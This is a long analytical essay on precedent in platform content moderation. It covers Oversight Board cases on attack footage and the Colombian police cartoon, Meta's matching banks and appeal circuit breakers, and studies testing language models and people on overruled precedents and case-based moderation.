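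Meta could also have distinguished the two posts by the size of the outlet. If its reason for keeping the governor post was {*k1*, *k2*, *k3*}, the precedent does not cover the casualty post, which lacks *k3*. The result model gives the same answer because it requires every keeping factor to be present. The outcome therefore depends on exactly what Meta decided about the governor post. Meta told the Board that it had considered the outlets' reach and their captions, but did not say whether good captions alone would have been enough. If the specialists had recorded which considerations were sufficient, everyone could have seen whether the casualty post qualified.

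The Board in effect rejected *k3* as a requirement by treating all three outlets alike. This seems right, because an allowance only for outlets with national reach could exclude a local newspaper in Guerrero that reported the murder of a candidate in its own town.

The Telegram post is easier to distinguish. It has a new removal factor, *r3*, and on the majority's reading it also lacks *k2*, so the reason for keeping the governor post up does not apply to it. Either difference would be enough. The minority can reach the opposite result by rejecting both. If a link is not publication, *r3* does not apply, and if the facts in the caption amount to reporting, the post has *k2*. It would then have to stay up for the same reason as the governor post. The model does not settle whether the link is publication or the caption is reporting, but it narrows a general dispute about similarity to those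 two questions.

Removing the Telegram post also sets a precedent, though a limited one. Suppose another outlet reports the killing in full and adds the same link. Neither the governor post nor the majority's ruling on the Telegram post settles this case, because the new post has *r3*, which the governor post lacked, and *k2*, which the Telegram post lacked. The next panel would have to decide whether good reporting outweighs a link to uncensored footage.

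### Who decides what counts as a factor

The model can test whether decisions are consistent only after somebody has listed the factors. Because no two posts are identical, whoever controls the list can avoid almost any precedent by listing a difference as a factor. Meta's original four decisions are consistent if *r4* is on the list, but they contradict each other if it is not and the reason was {*k1*, *k2*}.

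This is a known problem in the field. *Using Issues to Explain Legal Decisions* (2021) discusses American trade secrets law, the standard subject for such models. Researchers usually describe its cases with 26 factors, which allow 2<sup>26</sup> combinations (about 67 million), and each further factor would double that number. With so many possible cases, it is "all too easy" to avoid a precedent by pointing to a factor it did not include. The reason model reduces the problem but is far from solving it.

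Defenders of these models reply that precedents also control which factors a decision-maker may use. Bench-Capon and Atkinson (2021), in *Precedential Constraint*, note that researchers take the factors from past judgments, where judges explained which features mattered. They also argue that a court first works out which factors the facts support, then weighs them. Earlier cases constrain both stages, and Bench-Capon and Atkinson call those that constrain the first "ascription precedents". For example, a company that shows its secret to outsiders may lose legal protection. But one court held that showing drawings of parts to a limited number of outsiders for a particular purpose did not necessarily destroy their secrecy. The disclosure was relevant but too minor to count as a factor for the other side.

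The Board's ruling on the casualty post can serve as an ascription precedent. Outlets can play up violent footage to different degrees, and the Board held that saying a video has gone viral, in a post full of other facts, is not enough to count as playing it up. If Meta makes the same argument again, a later panel should find it hard to accept, although the ruling does not bind Meta's own staff.

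The defenders also propose dividing each case into issues, so that a factor matters only to the issue it belongs to. For violent footage, the issues might be public interest, safety and privacy. Meta would then have to explain whether the word "viral" makes a copycat attack more likely or harms the family, instead of just noting that the other posts did not use it. Dividing cases into issues also keeps the number of possible cases manageable. In the trade secrets example, each issue depends on at most five elements and so has at most 32 combinations. *Using Issues to Explain Legal Decisions* calculates that fewer than 150 precedents would settle them all. Meta's 213 documented allowances cover many different rules, but a large platform could clearly build a case library of useful size.

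This reply works well for features that somebody has already considered, but less well for new ones, which have no ascription precedent. A platform cannot just forbid new factors, because a moderator who had only seen genuine footage of killings would need a new factor to judge a realistic AI-generated video of a killing that never happened.

A platform could instead make new factors harder to introduce. Anyone who relies on one would have to write it down, explain which harm or interest it affects, check it against past decisions, and get approval from someone who is not deciding the case. If the platform had already kept posts that said a video went viral, either those decisions were wrong or the factor is an excuse. Language models will need these checks even more than people do, because a model can produce a plausible distinction for any post in seconds.

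### The Moscow concert hall

Three weeks before the Mexican decision, the Oversight Board had dealt with the same ban in *Footage of Moscow Terrorist Attack* (2024). On March 22, 2024, gunmen killed at least 143 people at Crocus City Hall, a concert venue in Moscow. A branch of Islamic State claimed responsibility. Two Facebook users posted clips that a bystander had apparently filmed in the building, one with prayers for the victims and the other with a statement that terrorism has no place in the world. A third posted a still image of the gunmen and victims, with a caption that supported the Russian people and reported Ukraine's denial of involvement.

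Meta's matching bank removed both clips within minutes, before either had 50 views. It missed the still image, for reasons the Board could not establish, and a human reviewer removed that post the next day after about 6,000 views. Meta had set the bank to remove posts without a penalty, but the human review led to one that stopped the user from creating content for 30 days. Meta therefore treated three people differently for breaking the same rule in much the same way, depending on whether software or a person caught them. It withdrew the penalty only after the Board selected the case.

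The majority held that all three posts deserved a newsworthiness allowance and ordered Meta to restore them behind warning screens. Much of the disagreement was about whether a factor counted for or against the posts. Meta counted their appearance shortly after the attack against them. The majority thought this timing made them more valuable, because people were still trying to find out what had happened and who was responsible. The minority argued that "the newsworthiness of the content counts against it remaining on the platform", since such videos spread fast and can retraumatise survivors and families. It added that warning screens do not protect the dignity of the dead once a viewer clicks through.

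The reason model can be applied only when everyone agrees which way each factor points, so disputes like this have to be settled first. The majority settled one question that Meta's published balancing test leaves open. It treated the lack of media freedom in Russia as a reason to keep the posts. The minority found this less persuasive because Russian and international media had covered the attack widely.

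The Oversight Board proposed a written exception instead of more allowances. Footage of a designated attack could stay up behind a warning screen if someone other than the attackers had produced it, the victims were visible but not personally identifiable, and the user was reporting on the attack, condemning it or raising awareness. Meta would not recommend the post to people who did not follow the account.

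The Board repeated this proposal within a month, in the Mexican decision, and said that it would have produced the same four results without any allowance. But Cabrera was identifiable, so the proposed wording did not cover him. The Board argued that the exception should cover him anyway, because he was a public figure at a public event and the footage did not degrade him. Yet it added nothing about public figures to the recommendation, so a reviewer who followed the text literally would still remove the casualty post.

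Meta restored the Moscow posts but has not adopted the exception. In January 2025, in an update to Meta's *Footage of Terrorist Attack in Moscow Bundle* (2024), the company said it would assess whether the exception was feasible. It had already considered warning screens in a policy review and worried that people would reuse the footage to glorify attacks. As a result of that review, Meta now removes all footage of this kind for a longer period after each attack, whatever the context, without penalizing the people who posted it. After that period, it removes only posts that glorify, support or represent the attack.

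Meta had promised a more detailed answer in 2026. In March 2026, it wrote in the appendix to its *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* that it was still assessing the proposal. It said the exception was technically complex to introduce in a way that allowed a rapid response to a crisis. The Board had suggested that matching banks could add the warning screen automatically, but a bank that only compares footage would also put the screen over a copy that praised the gunmen.

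### When a line of exceptions should become a rule

A written exception can protect posts that never reach a specialist, but wrongly applying one may do more harm than wrongly refusing an allowance. A wrong refusal deprives the public of a piece of news, often one available elsewhere, whereas a wrongly applied exception may leave up terrorist propaganda. The World Jewish Congress told the Board that many accomplices filmed and distributed footage of the Hamas attack of October 7, 2023, which makes it hard to tell who was a bystander. Under the Board's proposal, ordinary reviewers would have to make that distinction, often within hours of an attack. The Board accepted some of this and recommended that human experts assess each situation.

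An exception may be worth turning into a rule even if a company has rarely made it. Meta says it grants few allowances under this policy, but the number is low partly because so few posts reach anyone who can grant one. A better measure of the need for a rule would be how many posts in a random sample of removals should have qualified for an allowance.

Under the reason model, another test is whether recent decisions still required judgement. If the last twenty allowances all contained a reason that an earlier decision had accepted, and none involved a new factor in favour of removal, the specialists were applying an unwritten rule. Meta could write it down and let ordinary reviewers use it. If new factors keep appearing, as the link did in the Telegram post, it is too early to write a rule, because the drafters would be guessing at cases they had not seen. News reports on the killing of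 a politician may be ready for a written exception. Footage of identifiable victims in general probably isn't, since decisions have differed for a candidate at a rally, worshippers in a church and prisoners of war.

Nobody can apply this test without a record of past exceptions. In 2023 the Board asked Meta to list every "spirit of the policy" allowance it had applied at scale in the previous three years, with its reasons for starting and ending each one. In March 2026 Meta was still considering how to publish details of these decisions.

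As a halfway option, the company can publish the conditions for an exception but let only specialists apply it. The Board considers this better than relying on the general allowance, and has proposed the same arrangement for videos of teachers hitting children. It makes decisions easier to predict, and a user who is refused an exception can argue about specific conditions. But it does little for an outlet that cannot get a specialist to review its post.

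A written exception does not guarantee that reviewers will use it. In September 2026, the Oversight Board's *Graphic Videos From Iran* described two Instagram videos that Meta had removed after the crackdown on protests in January. One showed severely injured and apparently dead people in a Tehran hospital, and the other bodies in the morgues of Mashhad. Both captions warned viewers and explained what the footage documented. Meta's stated policy on graphic content leaves room for raising awareness of human rights abuses, but Meta restored the videos only after the Board raised the cases with the company.

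Meta said it had made a mistake, citing this part of the policy and the medical setting. Since the Sudan case, Meta seems to have become more willing to treat awareness-raising as an exception within the policy. But the policy still lists banned images separately, and a reviewer who goes straight to that list can easily miss the exception.

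## The Colombian police cartoon: a wrong decision copied by machine

In January 2022, Meta used another of its matching banks to remove a cartoon that, unlike the footage from Mexico and Moscow, broke none of its rules. More than two hundred people appealed the removal of their copies and nearly all of them won, but Meta left the cartoon in the bank.

### The cartoon

In September 2020, during protests over a police killing, a Facebook user in Colombia posted the cartoon as a comment on another user's post. According to the Oversight Board's *Colombian police cartoon* (2022), the cartoon imitates the crest of the National Police. Three officers with raised batons kick and beat a figure who lies bleeding beside a book and a pencil. The motto translates as "Baton and Kick".

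Sixteen months later, Meta removed the comment, which had three views and no reports from users. A reviewer had mistakenly added the cartoon to a bank of images linked to criminal organisations, and the software matched the comment to it. The user appealed, and Meta decided that the comment did not break its policy on dangerous organisations but did break its rule against inciting violence, so the comment stayed down. Meta admitted that both decisions were wrong only after the Board selected the case.

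Of the 215 users who appealed removals of the cartoon, 210 won. Meta did not let the Board publish the total number of removals, saying the figure would not accurately reflect the quality of the matching system. The Board called the number significant.

The user in this case was apparently one of the five whose appeals to Meta failed, which is how the case could reach the Board. The 210 users whose appeals succeeded had nothing left to challenge because their posts were restored, and people who never appealed to Meta could not go to the Board. If Meta had decided all 215 appeals correctly, the bank might have kept triggering removals of the cartoon without anyone outside the company finding out why.

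### How a bank copies a decision

A reviewer who finds an image that breaks a rule can propose adding it to a bank. Meta told the Board that two reviewers must agree before an image enters a bank under the policy on dangerous organisations. Meta blamed this mistake on a single reviewer, and the Board did not explain in its ruling how the cartoon got past the second.

Software then converts the image into a hash, a string of data that identifies it, and stores the hash in a bank for a particular policy or part of one. This kind of hash changes little when a picture is slightly altered, so the software can recognise altered copies. It can search older posts as well as new uploads. When it finds a match, it takes the action Meta has chosen for that bank, such as deleting the post or adding a warning screen.

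The system hashes the picture in a post and compares the result with the hashes of pictures in a bank. If it is close enough to one of them, the post gets the action stored for that banked picture. The rule ignores the caption and the account, so any two posts with the same picture get the same outcome. No human staff could match that consistency, but the outcome also stays the same when the posts differ in a relevant way. A protester who posted the cartoon and a newspaper that reproduced it in a report on censorship would both lose their posts.

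The Center for Democracy & Technology (2022), a digital rights group, inferred from the Board's description of the case that the bank held hashes of content Meta had already identified and did not detect new examples. If another artist had drawn the same beating from scratch, the bank would not have matched the drawing. A bank entry is therefore an extremely narrow precedent, even though it can determine what happens to thousands of posts.

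Meta also keeps "ignore" banks of harmless images, which stop its other systems from removing those images. It could efficiently apply a scaled allowance to the Vietnam War photograph by adding it to one of these banks, which would protect every copy at once. But this would also protect a copy with a caption that sexualised the child, unless another check caught the caption.

### Copying an outcome and following a reason

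A matching bank stores a picture's fingerprint and the outcome, but not the reason for the decision, which the reason model of precedent depends on. A reason can be guessed from the bank's name, which in this case referred to criminal organisations, but nobody has to check that the reason fits before the software acts. A reviewer who had to write "supports a criminal organisation" next to a drawing mocking the police might well have noticed the mistake.

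In the failed appeal, Meta rejected its original reason for removing the cartoon but upheld the removal for a different one. An earlier Board ruling, in a case about protests in Colombia, supported the opposite outcome. It stressed the public interest in criticism of the government, especially where people accuse the state of violating human rights. A reviewer could have applied that reasoning to the cartoon even though the ruling was about a different post, but software that compares pictures could not.

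Giving reasons for decisions does not prevent mistakes from spreading, since a court bound by a bad precedent can repeat the error as consistently as a machine. But courts can also distinguish or overrule the old case. Meta's appeal reviewers only restored individual posts, which left the bank entry in force for the next person who posted the cartoon.

### From successful appeals back to the bank

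Meta had partly linked successful appeals to its image banks. It was running one alert system for viral images in the banks and another for banked images that led to many successful appeals. The appeals over the cartoon set off an alert to an engineering team around the time Meta removed the comment. A month later, when the Board raised the case, Meta had still not reviewed the cartoon's entry in the bank. The Board could not tell whether the engineers had passed the alert to anyone responsible for deciding if the cartoon broke the rules.

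The Board asked Meta to reassess banked content that is often appealed, and often successfully, and to set a time limit for removing a wrong entry once it is flagged. It also asked Meta to publish, for each policy, how often its banks contain content that breaks no rule. At the time, Meta mostly checked banks one by one and did not measure their accuracy across a whole policy.

Meta agreed to the first two requests in part. As Meta's *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Comment with a Cartoon* explains, no single team runs all the banks, so each would keep its own time limits. For some established banks, staff already pulled items with many appeals within 48 hours for possible re-review. Meta expected more teams to adopt an "appeals circuit breaker", which suspends a cluster of banked content after a small number of successful appeals if the ratio of successful to unsuccessful appeals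 is also reasonable.

Meta refused to publish error rates, arguing that figures for individual banks could confuse people because a later stage of review may correct an earlier error. The cartoon case weakens this argument, because later review corrected 210 removals without correcting the bank entry that had caused them.

In June 2026, Meta's *Oversight Board recommendations* listed the first request as complete and the second as in progress. "Complete" means Meta has done what it agreed to do, which may be less than the Board asked for. Meta has also improved its alerts. According to Meta's *Symbols Adopted By Dangerous Organizations* (2025), a system now detects when banked content starts to match more harmless posts, and staff then review the entry again. This might catch errors that few users appeal, but Meta does not explain how the system recognises a harmless post or how quickly staff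 respond.

The Board regards that system as a result of the cartoon ruling. In *Symbols Adopted by Dangerous Organizations*, the Board asked for a similar alarm for the symbols that Meta associates with hate groups. Meta sorts these symbols into three lists and had never completed a systematic audit of two of them. A list of banned symbols can go wrong in much the same way as a bank, because one judgement about a symbol affects everyone who uses it. Meta replied that its alerts already cover symbols in its banks. In March 2026, it was still in the early stages of considering better guidance for the staff who add them.

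### What one bad entry costs

An example with invented numbers shows how much a circuit breaker can help. Suppose a cartoon is wrongly added to the bank and people post it 100 times a day for 100 days. Users appeal 5 percent of the removals, and 98 percent of those appeals succeed. If nobody corrects the bank, the software removes 10,000 posts. Appeals bring back 490, and the other 9,510 stay down.

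Suppose the company pulls any entry after ten successful appeals. Reaching ten takes about 204 removals on average (10 / (0.05 × 0.98)), and each day of delay after that adds another 100 removals.

| When the entry leaves the bank | Wrong removals |
|---|---|
| Never | 10,000 |
| Immediately after the appeals that trigger the rule | About 204 |
| Two days later | About 404 |
| Thirty days later | About 3,204 |

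The two-day delay resembles Meta's 48-hour practice, and the thirty-day delay resembles the cartoon case. Most of the damage in the last row comes from the delay, so answering the alert promptly would help much more than lowering the threshold from ten appeals to five.

Deleting the entry doesn't restore posts that were already removed. In the fastest case, about 194 of the 204 posts would still be down. The problem is worse if the software also searches old posts, as it seems to have done with the Colombian comment, because it can remove thousands of copies before anyone can appeal. The company therefore has to reverse every removal the entry caused, including those nobody challenged. Meta eventually did this for the cartoon and also cancelled the penalties.

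A rule that removes entries after a fixed number of successful appeals would also remove some correct ones. If reviewers wrongly granted 2 percent of appeals about a terrorist video that belongs in the bank, the tenth mistaken success would come after about 10,000 removals at the same appeal rate, and the video could then spread freely. The success rate easily separates the two cases, at 98 percent for the cartoon and 2 percent for the video. Meta's decision to combine a count with a ratio is therefore sensible.

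Appeal reviewers also need to record why an appeal succeeded, because the company can't tell from a count of successful appeals whether to withdraw the bank's entry or keep it. If the picture never broke a rule, the company should withdraw the entry, which amounts to overruling it. But some appeals succeed because of the caption, as the Mexican casualty post should have after the bank correctly matched its footage. Withdrawing the entry would then let through copies that praise the killing. It would be better to keep the entry and send matches with a reporting caption to a reviewer, which amounts to distinguishing it.

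### Whether language models notice an overruled precedent

A language model that reads past cases can take account of a caption, but it may still rely on a decision that the company has abandoned. The closest evidence on whether models would detect that a decision had been abandoned comes from American law. *Do LLMs Truly "Understand" When a Precedent Is Overruled?* (Zhang, Savelka and Ashley, 2025) tested five models on 236 pairs of US Supreme Court cases in which the later case explicitly overruled the earlier one.

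The models received the full text of the later opinion in all three tasks. In the first, they had to name every case that it overruled. In the second, they had to say whether it overruled a particular case, and the right answer was always yes. In the third, they had to say whether the earlier case had overruled the later one, which is impossible. In the second and third tasks, the models could answer "true", "false" or "unknown".

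| Model | Named the overruled cases | Confirmed the overruling | Rejected the reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 71% | 75% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73% | 42% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 33% | 6% | 63% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 1% | 12% | 92% |
| Qwen3 | 2% | 1% | 97% |

The models made three kinds of error in the naming task. Sometimes a model found one overruled case but missed another, as with *Payne v. Tennessee*, which overruled two. Other times it picked a case that the opinion mentioned but did not overrule, or named a case that was not in the text. One model answered that a 1914 decision had overruled a 1925 decision.

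Oddly, Gemini 2.5 Pro could usually name the overruled case but often did not confirm the overruling when asked directly. It answered "unknown" 131 times and wrongly answered "no" five times, while GPT-5 answered "unknown" three times and wrongly answered "no" 55 times. In moderation, an "unknown" would do less harm than a wrong "no" if it sent the post to a specialist, because a wrong "no" would let the model keep applying an overruled precedent.

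The high scores on the reversed question mean little, because a model that answered "false" to everything would have scored 100 percent. The models could also see the dates, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that they relied on simple chronology rather than an understanding of the opinions. The study contains no pairs in which the later case did not overrule the earlier one, so it doesn't measure how often a model would wrongly discard a good precedent. *Validate Your Authority* (2026) sets models the finer task of classifying how a later case treats an earlier one, for instance by overruling, criticising or distinguishing it.

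### From court opinions to moderation records

Some of the difficulty in the Supreme Court study would disappear on a platform. The median opinion was 17,607 words long, while a moderation record might be a paragraph. Old language was also a problem. GPT-5 correctly named the overruled cases in 82 percent of pairs decided since 1954 but only 35 percent of those from before 1882, though there were just 17 of these older pairs. The study also used models from 2025, and today's would probably do better.

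The platform's task is harder in other ways. Every opinion in the study explicitly overruled an earlier decision. Meta restored the cartoon 210 times without stating that it was overruling the bank entry, and a policy change can make a past decision obsolete without mentioning it. A model would have to infer that the old decision no longer counted.

The models in the study were given both the old decision and the document that overruled it, but a moderation system that retrieves cases by similarity may find only the old decision. If a user posts the police cartoon again, the closest match in a case library will be its earlier removal. A later memo reversing that decision may be worded too differently to be retrieved, and then even a model that interprets precedents perfectly could not take the reversal into account.

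Lawyers have long dealt with this problem by using citators, services that flag cases that later courts have overruled or criticised. *Legal Retrieval for Public Defenders* (2026) describes a search tool for defence lawyers. Its developers considered having it search all state and federal case law, but judged this too unreliable without information on which cases were still good law. The tool instead searches past briefs and internal guidance, some of which contain alerts about overturned cases.

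A platform controls its own records, so it can mark decisions as withdrawn and stop the search from returning them. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) includes a comparable arrangement in an experiment on whether cited legal clauses are still in force. Some versions give a language model the text of an amendment or a one-line note on the clause's status. Another version uses no language model and flags any clause that the official register lists as wholly or partly superseded, so it is exactly as accurate as the register. In moderation, this method would depend on the staff's record-keeping rather than the model's reading ability, and record-keeping was the problem in the Colombian case.

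A language model would still be useful for decisions that are only partly outdated. Suppose a platform removed a video both because it was graphic and because it showed a victim's face, and later relaxed its rule on graphic footage. The privacy reason still applies, so deleting the whole record would remove a valid precedent. A model could propose which reasons to keep, and a specialist could confirm the change.

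The platform also has to find the decisions that relied on a withdrawn precedent. This is easy with a matching bank, because the software can list every post removed for matching a given entry. If a language model made the decisions, the platform would have to find those that cited the withdrawn case and have the model review the posts again without it.

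## An experiment with binding precedents for people and language models

A platform that keeps its case library up to date still has to decide how much past decisions should constrain new ones. Reviewers could read the past cases and then decide freely, or the past cases could determine the outcome. Quan Ze Chen and Amy Zhang of the University of Washington tested both approaches with people, and the stricter one with a language model. They call their method case law grounding and describe it in a paper first posted in 2023 and finished in June 2025.

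### Case repositories

The broader idea appears in *Case Repositories* (2023), by Feng, Chen and colleagues, including Zhang. AI companies were steering their models with lists of general principles, often called constitutions. The paper argued that such principles give little help when values conflict or communities disagree, and proposed adding a library of judged cases.

Feng and colleagues would build the library in four steps. They would collect real questions from online forums, ask experts which features of each question matter, have a language model write variants that change those features, and ask the public to judge and improve the variants. They tried the early steps on legal advice, in six workshops with 20 legal experts. One question came from the owner of a mobile game company that sold its users' data. The experts wanted to know, among other things, whether children played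 the game and whether advertisers also collected data. A model then wrote three versions of the question. In one the advertisers collected nothing, in another they kept what they collected, and in the last they shared it with the company.

Features like these serve the same purpose as the factors in the reason model. A library built this way would also contain sets of cases that differ in one known respect, which ordinary moderation records lack. For the video of the politician's shooting, it could hold three copies of the same footage, with captions that report the killing, mourn the victim or praise the gunman. But the public's part was still a plan, and the paper did not test whether such a library improves anyone's decisions. Chen and Zhang ran that kind of test, using real past decisions instead of invented variants.

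### From fifteen cases to one decision

Suppose the private account's video of the shooting comes up for review under Chen and Zhang's method.

1. A program compares the new post's embedding with those of past posts and retrieves the fifteen most similar ones.
2. A person or a language model looks at each of the fifteen and marks whether it applies to the new post.
3. The most common outcome among the marked cases becomes the decision.

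If the reviewer marks five cases and three of those posts stayed up, the video stays up. If the marked cases are evenly split, the closest one breaks the tie.

Chen and Zhang call precedents binding when the decision has to follow from the marked cases in this way. In court, by contrast, one binding precedent that covers the case is enough, no matter how many loosely similar decisions went the other way. In their experiment every marked case has one vote, so two routine removals could outvote the specialists' careful decision on the news agency's video.

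The method also has an odd rule for posts that resemble nothing in the library. If the reviewer marks none of the fifteen cases, the closest one still determines the outcome. Marking none in effect distinguishes the post from all of them, so a moderation team would do better to escalate it.

Binding precedents still leave the reviewer a lot of freedom, because the reviewer chooses which cases count. If the fifteen cases include both kept and removed posts, a reviewer could reach either result by marking them selectively. Chen and Zhang calculated how accurate a reviewer who always made the best choice would be, counting a decision as correct whenever at least one retrieved case had the right outcome. The more cases they retrieved, the more consistently this reviewer reached perfect accuracy. A reviewer who wanted the wrong outcome would often have found a case to support it too.

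### The test

The experiment had two tasks. In one, participants decided whether to keep or remove comments from three Reddit communities: Games, Coronavirus and AmItheAsshole (where people describe a personal conflict and ask who was in the wrong). An answer counted as correct if it matched the community moderators' decision.

In the other task, participants rated the toxicity of a social media post from 1 to 5. The correct answer was the average rating that similar people had given the post earlier, rounded to a whole number. One group of raters had seen toxic posts but never been the target of one, and the other group had been targets. Chen and Zhang had planned a third group of people who had never seen toxic posts, but nobody they screened said they fit it.

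Chen and Zhang recruited 35 Reddit users through advertisements aimed at the communities, and 60 people through Prolific, a site for paid research participants. Each participant judged a batch of ten items using either written guidelines or retrieved cases. The guidelines for Reddit were the community's published rules. For toxicity, Chen and Zhang adapted the instructions the original raters had received.

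The language model was OpenAI's gpt-4-turbo-preview, which is old by the standards of 2026. With guidelines, it read the whole list and gave a decision. With cases, it saw the new post next to one retrieved case and its outcome at a time, and answered "relevant" or "not relevant". These answers were then counted in the same way as people's to produce the decision, so the model never decided about the post directly.

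The table shows how much more accurate each arrangement was than written guidelines, in percentage points.

| Group | People, binding cases | Model, binding cases | People, free to ignore the cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raters who had seen toxic posts but not been targets | +16.7 | +23.6 | No significant difference |
| Raters who had been targets | +19.1 | +20.8 | No significant difference |
| Coronavirus | +23.3 | +23.9 | No significant difference |
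| Games | +16.0 | +32.9 | No significant difference |
| AmItheAsshole | +3.3 (not significant) | +10.6 (not significant) | +20.0 |

Binding precedents therefore helped both people and the model in four of the five groups. The gains are large, but the human figures come from very few comments. Participants judged three batches from AmItheAsshole, two from Games and one from Coronavirus. Chen and Zhang aimed to have three people judge each batch under each method. If three people did so for Coronavirus, the gain of 23.3 points amounts to seven more correct answers out of thirty, all about the same ten comments.

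The statistical evidence is also stronger for the model than for people. Testing five groups makes it more likely that at least one will show a gain by chance. After a standard correction for this (Holm's method), the model's four gains would remain significant, but at most one of the four human gains would. One version of the paper also reports that the model improved significantly on larger datasets in all six groups tested.

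Chen and Zhang also estimated how accuracy would have changed with fewer retrieved cases. Accuracy stopped rising after about three cases for one group of toxicity raters and five for Coronavirus, but was still rising at ten for Games. With only one or three cases, the results were erratic. A platform would therefore have to find a suitable number of cases for each policy or community, and keep checking it as the library grows.

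### Reading the cases was not enough

The last column of the table matters most for platforms, because most would probably prefer to show reviewers some past cases and let them decide. The same participants produced both sets of human results with cases. After marking which of the fifteen cases applied, they also gave their own decision, which did not have to agree with the marked cases. In the four groups where binding precedents had helped, these free decisions were not significantly more accurate than decisions made with guidelines.

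Participants had the same information in both arrangements, so the cases' content alone cannot explain the gains. People seem to have recognised which past decisions were relevant but then departed from them in ways that reduced their agreement with the moderators, possibly because Chen and Zhang recruited ordinary users of each community. Users may decide according to their own preferences, while the past decisions reflect what the moderators do remove. Counting several past decisions also reduces the influence of any single mistake.

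This is some of the best available evidence that precedent must constrain reviewers to make them consistent with past practice, but it has two weaknesses. First, Chen and Zhang compared each arrangement with the guidelines but didn't compare the arrangements with each other. Binding precedents could do significantly better than the guidelines, and free decisions fail to, even if the two differed only slightly.

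The participants were also not really bound, since they marked which past cases were relevant without having to accept the binding decision that Chen and Zhang worked out from their marks. A moderator who knows that the marks will determine the decision has a reason to mark only the cases that lead to the preferred outcome. A platform could guard against this by hiding the past outcomes until the reviewer has marked the cases, or by having a second person mark a sample. The language model would need the same safeguard, since it saw each past outcome before judging whether the case was relevant.

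Schauer measures precedent by how often it makes a judge decide differently than she otherwise would have. The data could also be used to approximate this measure by counting how often the decision from the marked cases differed from the participant's own, although participants had already read the cases when they made their own decisions. The accuracy figures don't give this count. If the two decisions rarely differed, binding precedents would restrict reviewers little, but they could not improve accuracy much either.

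AmItheAsshole had the opposite result. Compared with using guidelines, its participants did 20 points better when they were free to ignore the cases, but only 3.3 points better when the cases were binding. Chen and Zhang suggest that the community is unusual because its moderators are lenient, even towards stories they suspect are invented. This might explain why the choice between rules and cases mattered less there, but not why participants did so well when they could decide freely. The result may be due to chance, since there were only about thirty comments. If it is real, it is a warning about exceptions, because this community's moderators were the most willing to leave doubtful posts up.

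### Language models that are free to ignore the cases

Chen and Zhang did not test non-binding precedents with the model because, they say, they could not fit all the precedents into one prompt in a way that let the model give a single decision. So the experiment cannot show whether a model also needs binding precedents, or whether it would follow relevant non-binding ones more faithfully than people did.

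Newer models can read far more text at once, and *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (Majumdar, Paul and colleagues, 2026) tested something close to the missing arrangement by having models judge 4,000 posts from the social network Bluesky. Some prompts contained the platform's policy in varying detail. Others contained roughly a hundred past examples, mostly posts that Bluesky had already labelled as sexual, rude, threatening and so on, but did not dictate how the model should use them.

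The researchers scored the models with F1, which combines the share of flagged posts that were unsafe with the share of unsafe posts that the model flagged. A perfect score is 1. On a random sample of 1,000 posts, Google's Gemini 3.5 scored 0.60 with the full policy and 0.59 with the best set of examples. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 scored 0.41 and 0.42, and the open model Gemma 4 scored 0.52 and 0.47. Only 27 of the posts were unsafe, so small differences mean little. For the two commercial models, examples did about as well as the full policy but cost 2.7 times as much to use with Gemini and 32 times as much with GPT-5.6.

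The examples were no better for the models than good written rules, which resembles the result when people were free to ignore the cases. But Majumdar and colleagues did not test binding the models, so this does not show that binding would have helped. There is also evidence that non-binding cases can help a model when added to the rules. In Mazzoni and Failla's test, adding five retrieved cases to the full list of rules made Jev between 5 and 22 percentage points better at choosing the exact outcome.

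Surprisingly, the models did worse with the Bluesky examples most similar to the new post than with typical examples of each kind of violation. With the similar examples, they flagged too many posts, especially as rude. This may be because of how the researchers chose the examples. For each label, they looked for the closest posts that Bluesky had moderated, but they added only ten safe posts and did not match these to the new post. The model therefore had many close precedents for flagging the post and probably none for leaving it alone.

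Chen and Zhang avoided this problem by choosing Reddit communities where comments were kept roughly as often as they were removed. A library of exceptions would usually be lopsided, as Meta's four published examples are. The program should search separately for the closest kept posts and the closest removed ones, and the platform has to record both. *Case as Judge* (2026), a paper on moderation by a vote of past cases, concedes that its method depends on the accuracy, coverage, balance and freshness of the library.

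The old decisions may also be wrong. Majumdar and colleagues checked 1,000 posts that Bluesky had labelled and judged about 16 percent of them safe.

### When the moderators disagree

In the Reddit task, accuracy meant agreement with what moderators had done, but moderators often disagree with one another. In *The Gray Area*, Alipour, Phadke and colleagues (2026) studied 4.3 million approvals and removals from 24 Reddit communities over five years. They called a case disputed if at least two moderators, human or automated, had taken opposite actions on the same post or comment. About one in seven actions were part of disputed cases.

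Many of these disputes were easy to settle. Reddit communities use bots that remove comments containing certain words, and people then restore the harmless ones. One bot's racism filter removed a comment about body fat because its author had jokingly called himself a "europoor". The study's two figures for the bots' role are hard to reconcile. Bots took part in cases that account for 46 percent of the disputed actions, but 87 percent of disputed sequences began with a bot and ended with a person. On either figure, much of the disagreement consisted of people correcting crude software.

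Disputes between people were harder. The researchers gave six language models a comment along with the community's name, description and rules, and asked whether to approve or remove the comment. They took the last recorded action as the correct answer. The scores below are macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for approving and for removing. Random guessing would score about 0.5 if both answers were equally common.

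| Model | Undisputed, people only | Disputed between people | Disputed, bot involved |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Mini | 0.59 | 0.42 | 0.56 |
| Gemini Flash | 0.60 | 0.46 | 0.60 |
| Llama 70B | 0.61 | 0.51 | 0.59 |
| Llama 8B | 0.60 | 0.39 | 0.56 |
| Qwen 32B | 0.58 | 0.52 | 0.56 |
| Qwen 7B | 0.60 | 0.46 | 0.57 |

No model did noticeably better than guessing on disputes between people. Scores are poor even on undisputed cases, which suggests that a community's published rules leave out much of what its moderators do. This supports Chen and Zhang's view that rules need cases to supplement them. It also means that the published rules, which their method beat, are a fairly weak baseline.

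Alipour and colleagues conclude that better models may not be enough to resolve these cases. Their evidence for this is weaker than their evidence that moderators disagree. They tested small or older models without giving them the rest of the conversation or any past decisions. They also measured how hard each case was by training a much simpler program to predict the outcome from the text alone. A current model given the whole thread might do much better.

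Some outcomes may be unpredictable however good the model is. One dispute between people was over a comment that began "Glad to see we're on our way back up!" Its author mentioned buying during quiet moments at work. The moderators eventually removed it. If two of them would have disagreed and the last one to act prevailed, the recorded answer depends partly on who was on duty.

In 11,587 pairs of opposite decisions by two people, the moderator who reversed the other had been in the role 51 days longer on average. The later decision may therefore be better informed, or the senior moderator may simply have more authority. The communities had chosen to publish their moderation logs, and most dealt with politics or other controversial subjects, so the rate of one in seven may not be typical of Reddit.

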